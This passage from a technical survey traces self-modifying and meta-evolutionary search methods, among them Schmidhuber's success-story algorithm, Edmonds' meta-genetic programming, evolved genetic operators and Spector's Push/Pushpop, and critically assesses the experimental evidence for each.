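Schmidhuber's claim to be first is harder to defend because of EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983. EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules, including rules for finding rules, as code that it could modify and test. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, objects that EURISKO depended heavily on its user to interpret results and remove unproductive rules. But Schmidhuber conceded in 1994 that his own single-level design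 had lacked a convincing way to assign credit. EURISKO was also a working system, so his claim depends on how much autonomy one requires.

Other papers claim more for the thesis than the abstract supports. *MetaGPT* (2023) dates the "first concrete implementations" of recursive self-improvement to the thesis, although the implemented language had not shown self-reference. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) traces the field to the thesis but describes the thesis as training neural networks that read and update their own weights. That description fits the networks Schmidhuber published in 1992 and 1993 much better than meta-evolution or PSALMs.

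### The objection to fixed operators

In the 1994 report, which he revised in January 1995, Schmidhuber criticised evolutionary methods for relying on "dumb" search strategies, such as random mutation and crossover, that do not adapt. Even after solving a hundred related problems, a GP system will still cut its trees at random points on the next one. A system that could rewrite its search strategy might learn which parts of a program are worth changing, and how.

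Evolving a mutation rate does not answer this objection. In his slides, Schmidhuber says that true learning to learn is more than adjusting a few settings, such as the mutation rates in evolution strategies. He also thinks it is not enough for one fixed algorithm to tune another, because the extra level typically just defers the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which earlier changes contributed to a later success.

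A system that can change its search strategy has to search for a good strategy as well as a good solution, so Schmidhuber accepts that on many toy problems a conventional algorithm with suitable built-in knowledge will be faster. At the start, the self-modifications are as random as any mutation. He expects self-modification to be worthwhile only in the long run, and only where the tasks have regularities to exploit.

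### The success-story algorithm

His new system replaces the population and levels with a program made of a row of memory cells. Each cell has a table of probabilities for the instructions it might contain. The computer draws an instruction from the current cell's table, executes it and moves on. Most instructions do ordinary work such as adding numbers or moving a robot, but a few raise or lower the probabilities in a chosen cell. A running program can therefore change which programs are likely to run later, including the ones that make further changes.

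A hand-written rule that the system cannot alter decides which changes to keep. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, call it the success-story algorithm. The regress of operators thus ends in a fixed judge, while the procedure that generates changes remains free to evolve. In simplified form, the algorithm works as follows:

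1. Before a change, it saves the old probabilities on a stack, with the current time and the total reward so far.
2. At a checkpoint, it calculates the average reward per time step since the latest surviving change.
3. It calculates the same average since the surviving change before that one, or since the start of the run if there is none.
4. If the first average is higher, the latest change stays. Otherwise the algorithm restores the old probabilities and repeats the comparison for the next change on the stack.

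A "change" here can be a whole sequence of modifications. Suppose the system makes one change at time 100 and another at time 200, and its total reward is 10 at time 100, 30 at time 200 and 45 at time 300. A checkpoint at time 300 gives these averages:

| Measured from | Reward since then | Time steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second change (time 200) | 15 | 100 | 0.15 |
| First change (time 100) | 35 | 200 | 0.175 |
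| Start (time 0) | 45 | 300 | 0.15 |

Reward since the second change averages 0.15 per step, which is below the 0.175 since the first change, so the algorithm undoes the second change. It then keeps the first change because 0.175 is above the average of 0.15 over the whole lifetime. The second change fails because reward fell from 0.2 per step between the two changes to 0.15 afterward, even though 0.15 is still better than the 0.1 of the first 100 steps.

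If R(t) is the total reward up to time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of the surviving changes, the checkpoint leaves only changes for which

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

The average reward per unit of time since each surviving change is therefore higher than the average since any earlier surviving change. This time includes what the system spends computing and testing its changes, so a learning method that takes too long lowers its own average.

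The averages run up to the present, so an early change also gets credit for rewards that arrive after later changes. A change that improves evolvability but brings little reward itself can therefore survive, provided the better changes it leads to come before a checkpoint removes it. Selection on immediate success would tend to eliminate such a change, as it eliminated the organisms with the best long-term mutation rate in Clune and colleagues' contests.

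A system that never changes itself also satisfies the inequality, since it has no changes to justify. So the algorithm alone would not prevent the kind of standstill that ends many searches with evolving mutation rates. Schmidhuber and colleagues prevent it by giving every instruction a minimum probability, 0.001 in their self-modification experiment, so that new changes keep occurring. The occasional fixed-size mutation that Rudolph suggested serves the same purpose.

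### Seven goals in a maze

One of the 1997 experiments tests how much the undoing helps. It uses a maze of 23 by 23 fields with seven goals, some much harder to reach than others. To reach a goal, the system must find a program made of instructions such as "walk until the left side is open, then turn left" and jumps that repeat earlier steps. The system uses Levin search, which tries programs under a growing time limit and gives more probable programs more time. After each success, a fixed learning rule raises the probabilities of the instructions in the successful program.

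The system first had to find the four easiest goals in each of ten rounds. It then did ten rounds with five goals, ten with six and ten with seven, keeping what it had learned. Schmidhuber and colleagues ran it with and without the success-story algorithm, choosing the best of 95 learning rates for each version. The table gives the number of steps in thousands.

| | Without undoing | With undoing |
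|---|---|---|
| First round with 4 goals | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| First round with 5 goals | 487 | 345 |
| First round with 6 goals | 192 | 85 |
| First round with 7 goals | 289 | 230 |
| All 40 rounds | 1,820 | 873 |

Levin search without learning needed about 27.8 million steps to find all seven goals once. Most of the reduction in steps came from the learning rule, and undoing some of its changes then halved the number still needed.

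The biggest gain in a first round came with six goals. After the fifth goal, the learning rule had strongly favoured the shortest program for reaching it, and the best program for the sixth goal required substantial changes to three sets of probabilities. As time passed without enough new reward, the algorithm undid some earlier changes, which made the sixth goal easier to find. At the end of the run, 63 changes remained, compared with 996 in the version that never undid any.

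The algorithm also made higher learning rates practical. The best rate was 0.2 with undoing and 0.05 without it, and the version with undoing solved every task at every rate tested. These results support the rule that keeps or rejects changes, but they are not evidence about evolving the source of those changes, because a person had written the learning rule and it stayed the same throughout.

### Runs with real self-modification

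In another experiment in the 1997 paper, the system used its own instructions to change its probabilities. It had to compute x + y, then x + y − z, then (x + y − z)², (x + y − z)⁴ and (x + y − z)⁸, with the harder functions gradually replacing the easier ones as it improved. After about 100 million trials, it computed the last function almost perfectly. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would need about 10¹⁷ trials, a billion times as many.

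However, random search for the final function is a weak baseline, because it doesn't build on solutions to the easier ones. The finished program consists of two subtractions and three multiplications, followed by a jump back to the start. Each function in the series needs only one more arithmetic instruction than the one before. An instruction has four parts with seven possible values each, so a search that kept each solution and tried every possible next instruction would have only 7⁴, or 2,401, candidates at each step. A fixed learning rule given the same series of tasks would have been a much more informative comparison.

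The 1994 report includes runs with self-modification switched off. In one task, an agent moved through a maze of 9 by 6 fields, received a reward at the goal and started again. Over a billion time steps without self-modification, it took an average of 12,637 steps to reach the goal. With self-modification, the average had fallen to 79.7 by the end of the run, and the shortest trip took 22 steps.

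The improvement is large, but switching off self-modification in this system also switches off all learning, so the comparison shows that the system learned but not whether a learning procedure that can change itself does better than a fixed one. Schmidhuber offers the runs as illustrations rather than a statistical evaluation. He reports that many surviving changes altered the probabilities of further self-modifications, which he interprets as learning how to learn. That effect would be the most relevant here, but he did not test it by freezing those probabilities while the rest of the system kept learning.

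In another task in the report, the system had to write the correct numbers into 30 variables, for a maximum reward of 30 per attempt. It modified itself less often over time, making 36,729 changes to its probabilities in the first million time steps but only about 4,000 per million after ten million steps. A similar fall in the mutation rate held back further adaptation in Clune and colleagues' experiments, but here the average reward continued to rise, from 10.5 after ten million steps to 23.7 after a billion. At one point during that time, the rate of change was back up to 6,600 per million steps.

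### Luck and easier tasks

The success-story algorithm evaluates each change on a single stretch of experience. It cannot compare that stretch with what would have happened without the change, so it may attribute rewards to the change that have other causes. Schmidhuber acknowledges that an apparently useful change may be a fluke.

A useless change can even survive indefinitely. Suppose the reward normally averages 0.2 per step, but the system is unlucky and earns a total of only 15 in its first 100 steps. If it then makes a change that has no effect and the reward returns to normal, the average since the change is 0.2. The lifetime average stays below 0.2 because it includes the bad start, so the algorithm will keep the change unless another unlucky stretch follows.

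The algorithm can keep a harmful change if the task becomes easier at the same time. Suppose that in the earlier example the second change halves the system's performance just as the task becomes three times as rewarding. Reward rises from 0.2 to 0.3 per step, and the total at time 300 is 60. The averages are 0.3 since the second change, 0.25 since the first and 0.2 over the lifetime, so both changes stay. If the task then returns to its old difficulty, reward falls to 0.1 per step. The algorithm can undo the harmful change only at time 400, when the averages since the two changes become equal at 0.2.

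When a task becomes harder, the algorithm may make the opposite error and discard useful changes. Schmidhuber replies that the system cannot tell whether its reward fell because the world changed or because of something it did earlier. Without further knowledge, he argues, it can only keep what has worked best so far. He expects a harmful change to survive mainly when later, useful changes more than make up for it. He adds that the system can still reverse the harmful change through a new self-modification.

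The algorithm does not help in environments where reward keeps falling whatever the system does, because no change can survive there. It also restores only the system's own probabilities, so it cannot reverse what the system has done to the world. Schmidhuber's later Gödel machine, which he dates to 2003, rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is useful, instead of relying on evidence from past rewards.

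Schmidhuber designed his algorithm for a system that runs only once and can never repeat an experience. A GP system can handle changing tasks more simply by running parents and children on the same test cases, so that a task that becomes easier helps both equally.

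## Edmonds' meta-genetic programming and its relatives

Testing parents and children on the same cases also provides a score for the operator that made the children. In the mid-1990s Astro Teller, at Carnegie Mellon University, used such scores to evolve operators in a separate population. His system, PADO, evolved programs that recognise images and sounds. Teller and Veloso (1995), in *Program Evolution for Data Mining*, describe these programs as graphs. Each node performs an action, such as adding two numbers, and then determines which of its outgoing arrows leads to the next action.

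Crossover is harder with graphs than with trees. Two trees can exchange subtrees and still run because every subtree is a complete expression, but cutting a piece from a graph leaves loose arrows on both sides, with no obvious rule for reconnecting them. Teller (1996), in *Evolving Programmers*, therefore let the rule evolve. His "SMART" operators are programs that take in members of the main population and return altered ones. They can start out random, and each is scored by how fit its output programs are compared with its input programs. In PADO, SMART operators carried out both crossover, which made 85% of the programs in each generation, and mutation, which made another 5%.

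Teller reported good results with these operators, but in *Algorithm Evolution with Internal Reinforcement for Signal Understanding* (Teller, 1998) he concedes that the 1996 work did not prove that he had overcome the difficulties of evolving such complex programs. He also found it very hard to see how a typical operator arrived at its output, which hindered further improvement. In his thesis he turned to a procedure he designed himself, which estimates how much each part of a program contributes to its answers and uses the estimates to guide mutation and crossover.

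Teller's system is also difficult to compare with ordinary GP because graph programs have no standard crossover. Bruce Edmonds, of Manchester Metropolitan University, avoided this problem by evolving operators for ordinary program trees. He described the method in a January 1998 report, *Meta-Genetic Programming*, and published a revised version under the same title in 2001.

### The operator language

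An operator in MGP is itself a tree. It takes two parent programs, each with one randomly chosen point marked, and its instructions pass along trees with one marked point. Edmonds puts the root at the bottom of a tree, so "up" means towards the leaves.

| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| rand1, rand2 | The first or second parent, with its random point marked |
| bott1, bott2 | The first or second parent, with its root marked |
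| up1, up2 | The same tree, with the mark moved up the first or second branch |
| down, down1 | The same tree, with the mark moved one step towards the root |
| top | Only the subtree at the mark |
| subs | The second input, with its marked subtree replaced by a copy of the marked subtree of the first |

The instructions down and down1 do the same thing. Edmonds included both so that random operators would not contain more upward moves than downward ones.

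Take the operator (subs (up1 bott1) (up2 bott2)), and let the parents be (OR (NOT a) (AND b c)) and (AND c d). It works as follows:

1. bott1 returns the first parent with its root, OR, marked.
2. up1 moves the mark to the first branch, (NOT a).
3. bott2 returns the second parent with its root marked, and up2 moves that mark to d.
4. subs puts a copy of (NOT a) in place of d, so the child is (AND c (NOT a)).

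The familiar operators are very short in this language. The single instruction rand1 copies the first parent. The operator (subs rand1 rand2), which Edmonds calls cut-and-graft, puts a random subtree of the first parent at a random point in the second, as subtree crossover does in ordinary GP.

### Why the first trials failed

The first trials of MGP failed because the base population lost its variation too quickly. To find out why, Edmonds generated 200 random operators and applied each to 50 pairs of parents from a population of 10,000 random programs. The task was even parity with three inputs, in which a program must return "true" when an even number of its inputs are true. The inputs have eight possible combinations, so a program that guesses gets about four right.

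*Meta-Genetic Programming* gives these averages before and after the operators had acted:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | 4.01 | 4.06 |
| Standard deviation of fitness | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Maximum depth of a program | 7 | 6.15 |

The small rise in fitness came from the choice of parents. Edmonds picked parents with a probability proportional to their fitness, which by itself should raise the mean by the variance divided by the mean, to about 4.11. The operators therefore undid about half of that gain. The spread also fell by 9% in one generation. At that rate it would fall to 0.24 after ten generations, leaving little variation for selection to act on.

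Of the 200 operators, 59 did nothing but copy. Operators that combined material from both parents lowered fitness on average, while those that used only one parent had little effect. Edmonds then compared operators with and without particular instructions. The table's middle column gives the average change in fitness relative to all operators, in standard deviations, and the last column gives the spread of the children's fitness as a multiple of the parents'. Some of the figures appear only in the 1998 version of *Meta-Genetic Programming*.

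| Operators | Relative change in fitness | Spread of fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Without rand1 or rand2 | +0.29 | 1.01 |
| With rand1 and rand2 | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| Without top | +0.05 | 1.01 |
| With top | −0.04 | 0.84 |
| Without subs | +0.21 | 0.90 |
| With subs | −0.18 | 0.92 |

Operators without top preserved the spread, as did operators without the rand instructions. Edmonds concluded that leaving out either would probably be enough, but he left out both because the figures suggested this would also give the largest gains in fitness.

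Leaving out the rand instructions ruled out cut-and-graft, which needs them. Operators equivalent to cut-and-graft multiplied fitness by 0.98 on average, which is worse than the average operator, but they were good at preserving variety. Edmonds took this as a sign that an occasional large improvement may matter more than the average change, the same distinction that separated operators A and B in the earlier example. Without the rand instructions, no operator can pick a random point, so MGP could no longer rediscover ordinary crossover even if it was the best operator. The harm may have come mainly from using top and rand together, since (top rand1) replaces a program with a random fragment of itself. Removing only top might have preserved both variety and crossover, but Edmonds does not report trying this.

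The reduced language also makes copying easy. Without top, an operator that contains no subs can only move the mark, so it returns one of its parents unchanged.

### Repairs to the scoring

An operator's basic score is the fitness of its children divided by the average fitness of their parents. If two parents have fitnesses of 10 and 8 and the child has 9, the operator scores 1 for that child. Most operators that changed anything scored below 1, so operators that only copied, at exactly 1, soon took over the population. Edmonds found that MGP worked only after several changes:

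- He averaged each operator's score over the last three generations.
- He gave new operators a score of 1 to begin with.
- He heavily reduced the score of operators that had no effect on fitness.
- He selected by rank, so that an operator's chances depended on its position in the order and not on the size of its lead.

Ranking was necessary because the scores were so close. If selection were proportional to fitness, an operator that scored 1.01 would have only about 3% more offspring than one that scored 0.98, and the ratio of their numbers would take about 36 generations to triple.

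But ranking magnifies chance differences as well as real ones, and each score depended on very few children. The main test had 600 base programs and 200 operators, so an operator made about three children per generation on average. Even a score averaged over three generations would cover only about nine children, too few to judge an operator like B, which succeeds once in 20 attempts. Most operators were also new in each generation, so they presumably had no earlier scores to average.

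Edmonds later suggested scoring operators on more than the average change. The score would also reward them for preserving variation and for occasional sharp improvements, and would consider how much they enlarge programs. He did not test such a score.

### The parity test

Edmonds' main test was odd parity with four inputs, in which the correct output is "true" when one or three of the inputs are true. Programs could use AND, OR and NOT. Fitness was the number of correct answers out of 16, minus a penalty of at most 1 for depth.

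Parity is hard for GP because partial solutions gain little fitness. Changing any one input changes the correct answer, so a program that ignores any of the four inputs gets exactly eight of the 16 cases right, the same as a program that always returns "true". Parity is one of 65,536 possible functions of four inputs, and Edmonds sampled 50,000 random expressions and found that it is extremely rare among the shallow ones.

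Both methods had a base population of 600. MGP also had its 200 evolving operators, and a third population of ten fixed operators varied them. Nine of the ten performed cut-and-graft, a kind of crossover that the evolving operators could not perform, and the tenth made copies.

Edmonds made 14 runs with each method. In the best MGP run, a perfect program appeared after 36 generations, or 28,800 evaluations. The best run of ordinary GP took 93 generations, or 55,800 evaluations. The MGP total counts each of the 200 operators as one evaluation per generation, which if anything favors ordinary GP. The 1998 version of *Meta-Genetic Programming* gives times for the same two results on the same computer, 1,050 minutes for MGP and 2,380 for ordinary GP. A generation of MGP therefore took about 14% longer, although it counts as 33% more evaluations.

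Best runs are weak evidence, though. The ratio found here was 1.94. If two identical methods had the same constant chance of success at every evaluation and got the same number of runs, one method's best run would be at least 1.94 times as fast as the other's about 68% of the time. Real runs probably vary less, since none succeeds immediately, but a gap of this size could easily be luck.

The success rate would be more useful, but Edmonds does not state it for either method. Restarting MGP until a run succeeded would take an average of about 58,000 evaluations if half of all runs found a solution within 28,800 evaluations, and about 400,000 if only one in 14 did.

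Even the general shape of the results changed with more runs. In 1998, with six runs of each method, Edmonds wrote that ordinary GP did better at the start and then flattened out, whereas MGP flattened much less. In 2001, with 14 runs of each, he wrote in *Meta-Genetic Programming* that MGP climbed in an almost straight line and then stopped, while ordinary GP kept improving ever more slowly. He called each pattern perhaps the clearest sign of MGP's potential.

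### Growth and the depth limit

Programs grew in ordinary GP too, but MGP could evolve operators that were especially good at enlarging them. Edmonds attributes the fastest growth to operators with more than one subs, which sometimes slowed a run drastically.

A small example shows why a second subs makes such a difference. The operator (subs bott1 (up1 bott1)) replaces the first branch of a program with a copy of the whole program. If the program has 15 nodes and two branches of seven nodes each, the child has 23 nodes, and each further application adds another eight. With a second subs, an operator can replace both branches with the whole program:

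(subs bott1 (up2 (down (subs bott1 (up1 bott1)))))

The program now roughly doubles in size with each application. After ten applications it has 16,383 nodes, compared with 95 under the simpler operator. If its root is AND or OR, the larger program still gives the same answers as the original, because (AND p p) and (OR p p) both have the same value as p.

Growth was partly a response to the problem, not only a defect of the operators. Edmonds' sample also showed that better solutions to this problem are more common among deeper expressions, so selection favoured operators that made programs deeper. In the 1998 experiments he imposed a depth limit of 15.

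Under tighter limits, progress ended once programs reached the limit, which took about 30 generations in a run with a soft limit of 10 and about 40 in an earlier run with a limit of 14. A solution was still possible within the limit of 10. The exclusive "or" of two inputs, which is true when exactly one of them is, can be written (AND (OR a b) (NOT (AND a b))). Nesting this formula inside itself gives a perfect four-input program with 36 nodes and seven levels.

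According to Edmonds, the limit probably interfered with the evolved operators, because they had evolved when insertion could freely make programs deeper, which it could no longer do near the limit. He suggests letting an operator act partially when its full effect would exceed the limit, or adding a mechanism that shortens programs without reducing their fitness much.

Edmonds counted the operators' instructions during a run. When progress stopped, up1, up2 and down had become rare, and the operators had become combinations of subs, bott1 and bott2 that amounted to copying. For example, (subs bott1 bott2) replaces the whole second parent with the whole first parent.

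The penalty on copying did not prevent this, perhaps because the scoring did not always detect a copy when the operator took two parents. If the parents have fitnesses of 12 and 10, an operator that copies the first scores 12/11, or 1.09. If the parents are swapped, it scores 10/11, or 0.91. Its average is still 1, but on any given pair it appears to have changed something.

### What caused the faster start

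Even if MGP did find solutions sooner, its evolving operators may not have been the reason. MGP also used ranking, which selects much more strongly than the fitness-proportionate method used in the ordinary GP runs. Edmonds (1998) says that ordinary GP did worse under ranking, so leaving ranking out did not put it at a disadvantage. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the evolving operators from that of the stronger selection. Edmonds thought MGP could tolerate the stronger selection because its operators put more variation into the base population.

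The operator language also differed. Insertion at fixed places near the root may suit parity better than insertion at random points, in which case 200 random operators that never evolved might have done equally well. The most informative control would have been a run with such operators under the same ranking. Edmonds also chose the instructions after measuring their effects on three-input parity, so he had done some of the adaptation to the problem himself before the runs began.

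Edmonds calls the results preliminary and MGP "brittle". In 1998 he conjectured that MGP would help on difficult problems and do worse on simpler ones. In 2001 he suggested only that it might be useful on difficult problems as a slightly greedy search, one that pursues immediate gains. Both versions list thorough trials on a variety of problems as future work.

### Operators that recombine operators

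Edmonds also sketched a version without a fixed top level, in which the operators vary one another. He doubted that the same operators would be best for changing both task programs and operators, since these are different problems.

Kantschik, Dittrich, Brameier and colleagues (1999), in *Meta-Evolution in Graph GP*, tested this idea on programs written as graphs. The task was speaker recognition, identifying people by their voices. When the recombination operators simply recombined themselves, the system did not work well, as Edmonds had expected. The researchers then added a meta-level of separate operators that recombined the operators below. With this level in place, the meta-level operators could even recombine themselves.

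The resulting system did better overall than the other versions of graph GP that the group tried, including those that varied the recombination operators in other ways. This supports a division of labour between the levels. It also shows that the top level doesn't have to be fixed, although an operator at that level still has to recombine both its own level and the one below. The group tested the system on a single task and compared it only with other forms of graph GP, so the results don't show that it would beat a good hand-written operator on ordinary program trees.

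### Evolving combinations of hand-written operators

Edmonds' operators consist of very basic steps, and a random combination of such steps usually does harm or nothing. An alternative is to start from complete operators that already work and let evolution combine them. Cruz-Salinas and Gomez Perdomo (2017), in *Self-adaptation of Genetic Operators Through Genetic Programming Techniques*, did this for numerical optimisation, where a solution is a list of numbers. Of the six operators they supplied, two alter a single solution, by swapping two of its numbers or adding random noise to one. The other four are forms of crossover, such as averaging two parents.

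An evolving operator is a tree of these parts. It might average two parents, add noise to the result and then cross that with the second parent again. The system keeps 16 such trees, which start with a depth of at most four, and gives each a rate, its chance of being the one that a solution uses. In each generation, the system does the following:

1. For every solution, it draws an operator according to the rates and a mate according to fitness.
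2. It applies the operator to the pair in both orders and keeps the better child.
3. It replaces the solution with this child only if the child is at least as good.
4. It gives the operator a positive vote if the child is better than the solution and a negative vote if not.
5. It raises the rates of operators with more positive than negative votes, lowers the rates of those with more negative ones, and recombines and mutates the operator trees.

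Step 3 makes bad operators much less dangerous than in MGP, since they waste evaluations but never damage a solution. The votes depend on how often an operator succeeds, so a few very bad children can't outweigh its successes as they can in an average. However, the votes don't reflect the size of an improvement, so an operator that makes large improvements only rarely will still lose votes. Copying can win votes, because a copy of a mate that is fitter than the current solution counts as an improvement.

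It is not entirely clear how strongly selection acted on the operator trees. According to the text, operators become parents in proportion to their quality, but the published pseudocode shuffles all 16 and recombines them in pairs, regardless of their rates. If the program followed the pseudocode, the rates determined only which operators were applied to the solutions, not which ones had offspring.

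Cruz-Salinas and Gomez Perdomo tested the system on 15 standard functions, the harder ones with 1,000 dimensions, and repeated each experiment 50 times. They compared it with a simple genetic algorithm with fixed operators and with HAEA, an earlier method by Gomez that used the same six operators and adapted their rates but could not combine them into new ones. HAEA is the kind of control that Edmonds' experiment lacked, because it shows how much the system gains from adapting the rates alone.

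The table gives median errors after 500 generations with 100 solutions. The best possible value is zero in every case.

| Function | Fixed operators | Evolving rates (HAEA) | Evolving operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.40 |
| Griewangk | 930 | 550 | 8.2 |
| Rastrigin | 8,200 | 4,300 | 790 |
| Rosenbrock | 5,500 | 3,500 | 1,060 |
| Bohachevsky | 99,000 | 60,000 | 160 |
| Schwefel | 400,000 | 182,000 | 36,000 |

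Evolving the operators reduced the error on all of these functions, by a factor of about 3 on Rosenbrock and of several hundred on Bohachevsky. Results on the easy functions were more mixed. HAEA came closer to zero on the three simplest with 100 solutions, but all three methods had errors below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the difference doesn't matter in practice. On two functions designed to lead a search to the wrong peak, the fixed operators found the exact optimum and the evolving ones ended very slightly short of it.

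The two rivals stopped improving early on the hard functions, while the evolving operators were in some cases still making progress at the end. The operator trees also stayed varied. During a run on the Ackley function they became more alike and then diverged again, and in the runs whose rates the paper plots, no operator's rate settled near 1. The researchers credit this variety with delaying convergence. They did not test this explanation, which they could have done by occasionally replacing the operators with random new trees to supply variety without selection.

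Most of the differences from HAEA were statistically significant. One exception was the Schwefel function with 50 solutions, where the difference between median errors of 85,000 and 240,000 was not significant, although the reported spreads were only about 17,000 and 8,000. One of the published figures is probably wrong.

The comparison may also favour the new method by allowing it more evaluations. Cruz-Salinas and Gomez Perdomo ran every method for 500 generations instead of giving each the same number of evaluations, and the evolving operators require two evaluations per solution in each generation. They do not say how many the rivals used. But on the hard functions both rivals had stopped improving well before generation 500, so doubling their evaluations would probably not have closed the gap.

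A more serious limitation is that the researchers did not run CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which directions and distances of mutation work best, even though they describe it as one of the most successful methods for this kind of problem. Their system was also still far from the optimum on several functions. On Rastrigin, for instance, its error over 1,000 dimensions was 790, which is about what a search would have if nearly four-fifths of its numbers were stuck in the dip next to the correct one.

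## Pushpop: programs that make their own children

Teller, Edmonds and their successors kept operators separate from the programs they altered, so every operator needed its own score. Lee Spector of Hampshire College described Pushpop in *Autoconstructive evolution* (2001). Pushpop needs no such scores because each program contains the code that builds its children. Running a program once produces both an answer to the problem and a child.

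### Why Spector moved reproduction into the program

Spector (2010), in *Towards practical autoconstructive evolution*, says that researchers have very little idea how best to generate children in standard GP, and none for richer kinds of program. In nature, ways of reproducing evolved along with the organisms that use them. He wanted programs to control their own mutation rates, as well as when they reproduce and whether they mate.

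He has two objections to meta-genetic programming. The operators can usually make only a restricted range of changes, and they are separate from the programs they act on. The separation matters because an operator that suits one program may ruin another. Suppose an operator always replaces a program's last instruction. This helps a program whose only mistake is there but harms one whose last instruction is already right. If the operator is in a separate population, it will be applied to both kinds of program, and its score will average the results. An operator that a program inherits with the rest of its code can stay with the kind of program it suits.

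Programs that copy themselves already existed in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Tierra, a world where tens of thousands of types of self-copying program evolved from a single ancestor. In Tierra, as in Avida, a program reserves memory for its child, then loops through its own instructions, copying them one by one. The copy is normally exact, and changes come from mutations that the system imposes.

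Spector points out that these systems have hand-written ancestors, rely on what he calls "cosmic ray" mutation from outside the program, and are weak at solving problems. Pushpop starts from random programs, and any difference between a parent and its child has to come from the parent's own code. Clune and colleagues could read the evolved mutation rate directly from their Avida populations, but Pushpop has no mutation rate setting, so a researcher has to compare children with their parents to find out how much they vary.

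Spector had been working towards this since 1996, when he experimented with programs that rewrite themselves while they run. The programs were lists of instructions, and one instruction copied part of the list over another part, using positions the program had computed. The method was harder to use with trees, because crossover made the position numbers meaningless and trees could grow explosively. To reproduce, a program that can rewrite its own code only has to leave the altered code behind as a child.

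### The Push language

Such programs need a language in which almost any rearrangement of the code still runs. *Genetic Programming and Autoconstructive Evolution with the Push Programming Language* (Spector and Robinson, 2002) presents Push for this purpose, along with two systems that use it. PushGP is a genetic programming system with handwritten operators, while Pushpop evolves its own.

Push stores data in stacks, which are piles of values that the computer adds to and removes from at the top. Each type of data has its own stack, so integers, decimal numbers and truth values never mix. When the computer reaches a number in a program, it puts it on the matching stack. When it reaches an instruction, it takes the inputs from the tops of the stacks and puts the result on the stack for its type. Instructions therefore follow their inputs, and `2 3 INTEGER.*` multiplies 2 by 3. The computer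 skips an instruction if a stack holds too few values for it.

One of Spector's examples, in the notation of the later version Push3, is

`( 2 BOOLEAN.AND 4.1 TRUE INTEGER./ FALSE 3 5.2 BOOLEAN.OR INTEGER.* FLOAT.+ )`

The table shows the stacks after each step, with the top of each stack on the right.

| Step | Integers | Decimals | Truth values |
|---|---|---|---|
| `2` | 2 | | |
| `BOOLEAN.AND` (skipped) | 2 | | |
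| `4.1` | 2 | 4.1 | |
| `TRUE` | 2 | 4.1 | TRUE |
| `INTEGER./` (skipped) | 2 | 4.1 | TRUE |
| `FALSE` | 2 | 4.1 | TRUE, FALSE |
| `3` | 2, 3 | 4.1 | TRUE, FALSE |
| `5.2` | 2, 3 | 4.1, 5.2 | TRUE, FALSE |
| `BOOLEAN.OR` | 2, 3 | 4.1, 5.2 | TRUE |
| `INTEGER.*` | 6 | 4.1, 5.2 | TRUE |
| `FLOAT.+` | 6 | 9.3 | TRUE |

The computer skips BOOLEAN.AND because there are no truth values yet, and INTEGER./ because it needs two integers to divide. The tidier program `( 2 3 INTEGER.* 4.1 5.2 FLOAT.+ TRUE FALSE BOOLEAN.OR )` leaves the same three results. The only syntax rule is that parentheses must balance, so a program cannot build an ungrammatical child, although it can easily build one that does nothing useful.

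Code is also a type of data and has its own stack. A program can put code on this stack, take it apart, combine it with other code and run the result. In another of Spector's examples, the code stack starts with a copy of the whole program, which begins by putting 3.14 on the decimal stack.

CODE.REVERSE then reverses the copy, and CODE.CDR removes its first element. The program reads its input twice and checks whether the input is greater than 5. CODE.QUOTE places the multiplication instruction on the code stack without running it, and CODE.IF selects whether to run that instruction or the reversed copy. The program runs the copy if the input is above 5, while for an input of 4 it multiplies 4 by 3.14 and gets 12.56.

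### How a program builds a child

The same instructions can build children. Pushpop has a separate data type for children, but in the simplified version used here, the code stack starts with a copy of the program, and the code on top of the stack at the end of a run is the child. The made-up program below computes x² + x from the input x and then removes the first element of the copy, using an instruction that its descendants inherit.

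| Generation | Program | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `( IN IN IN INTEGER.* INTEGER.+ CODE.CDR )` | x² + x |
| 1 | `( IN IN INTEGER.* INTEGER.+ CODE.CDR )` | x² |
| 2 | `( IN INTEGER.* INTEGER.+ CODE.CDR )` | x |
| 3 | `( INTEGER.* INTEGER.+ CODE.CDR )` | none |

Every child differs from its parent, but the program is empty by the sixth generation, so the lineage dies out. If the task were to compute x², the first child would do it perfectly, but that child's own child would not. A reproduction procedure can therefore produce a solution and fail to pass it on.

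If the first program used CODE.REVERSE instead of CODE.CDR, its child would be `( CODE.REVERSE INTEGER.+ INTEGER.* IN IN IN )`, which returns x. That child would reverse its own code and recreate its parent, so the lineage would alternate between the two programs forever.

To find anything new, a lineage needs a source of code it does not already contain. Push3's CODE.RAND instruction generates random code, which a program can add to its child. How much it adds, and where, depends on the rest of the program. In this sense mutation evolves, although programs build it from a random-code instruction that the designer supplied.

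The other source is the rest of the population. Pushpop has instructions that fetch another program's code, which a program can cut up and insert into its child. This is how programs mate, and crossover is one of many possible forms. Only the program that runs the instruction is the mother, and the other program doesn't have to do anything.

### One generation of Pushpop

Pushpop combines testing and reproduction as follows:

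1. It creates a population of random programs.
2. It runs every program on every test case. Each run gives an answer, which counts towards the program's fitness, and may also give a potential child.
3. It holds tournaments of two, in which the fitter program wins the right to place children in the next generation.
4. It checks the children against the rules on clones and duplicates described below.
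5. If there are too few acceptable children to fill the next generation, it adds new random programs, and then returns to step 2.

With ten test cases, a program can produce up to ten potential children. They may differ, because the code that builds them can use the input or random instructions. The program in the table above would build the same child ten times. Programs have to build children before the tournaments, so much of this work is wasted on programs that lose.

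Tournaments of two are a mild form of selection. If there are as many tournaments as programs, each program takes part in two on average. The best program wins about two, and a program in the middle of the ranking wins about one.

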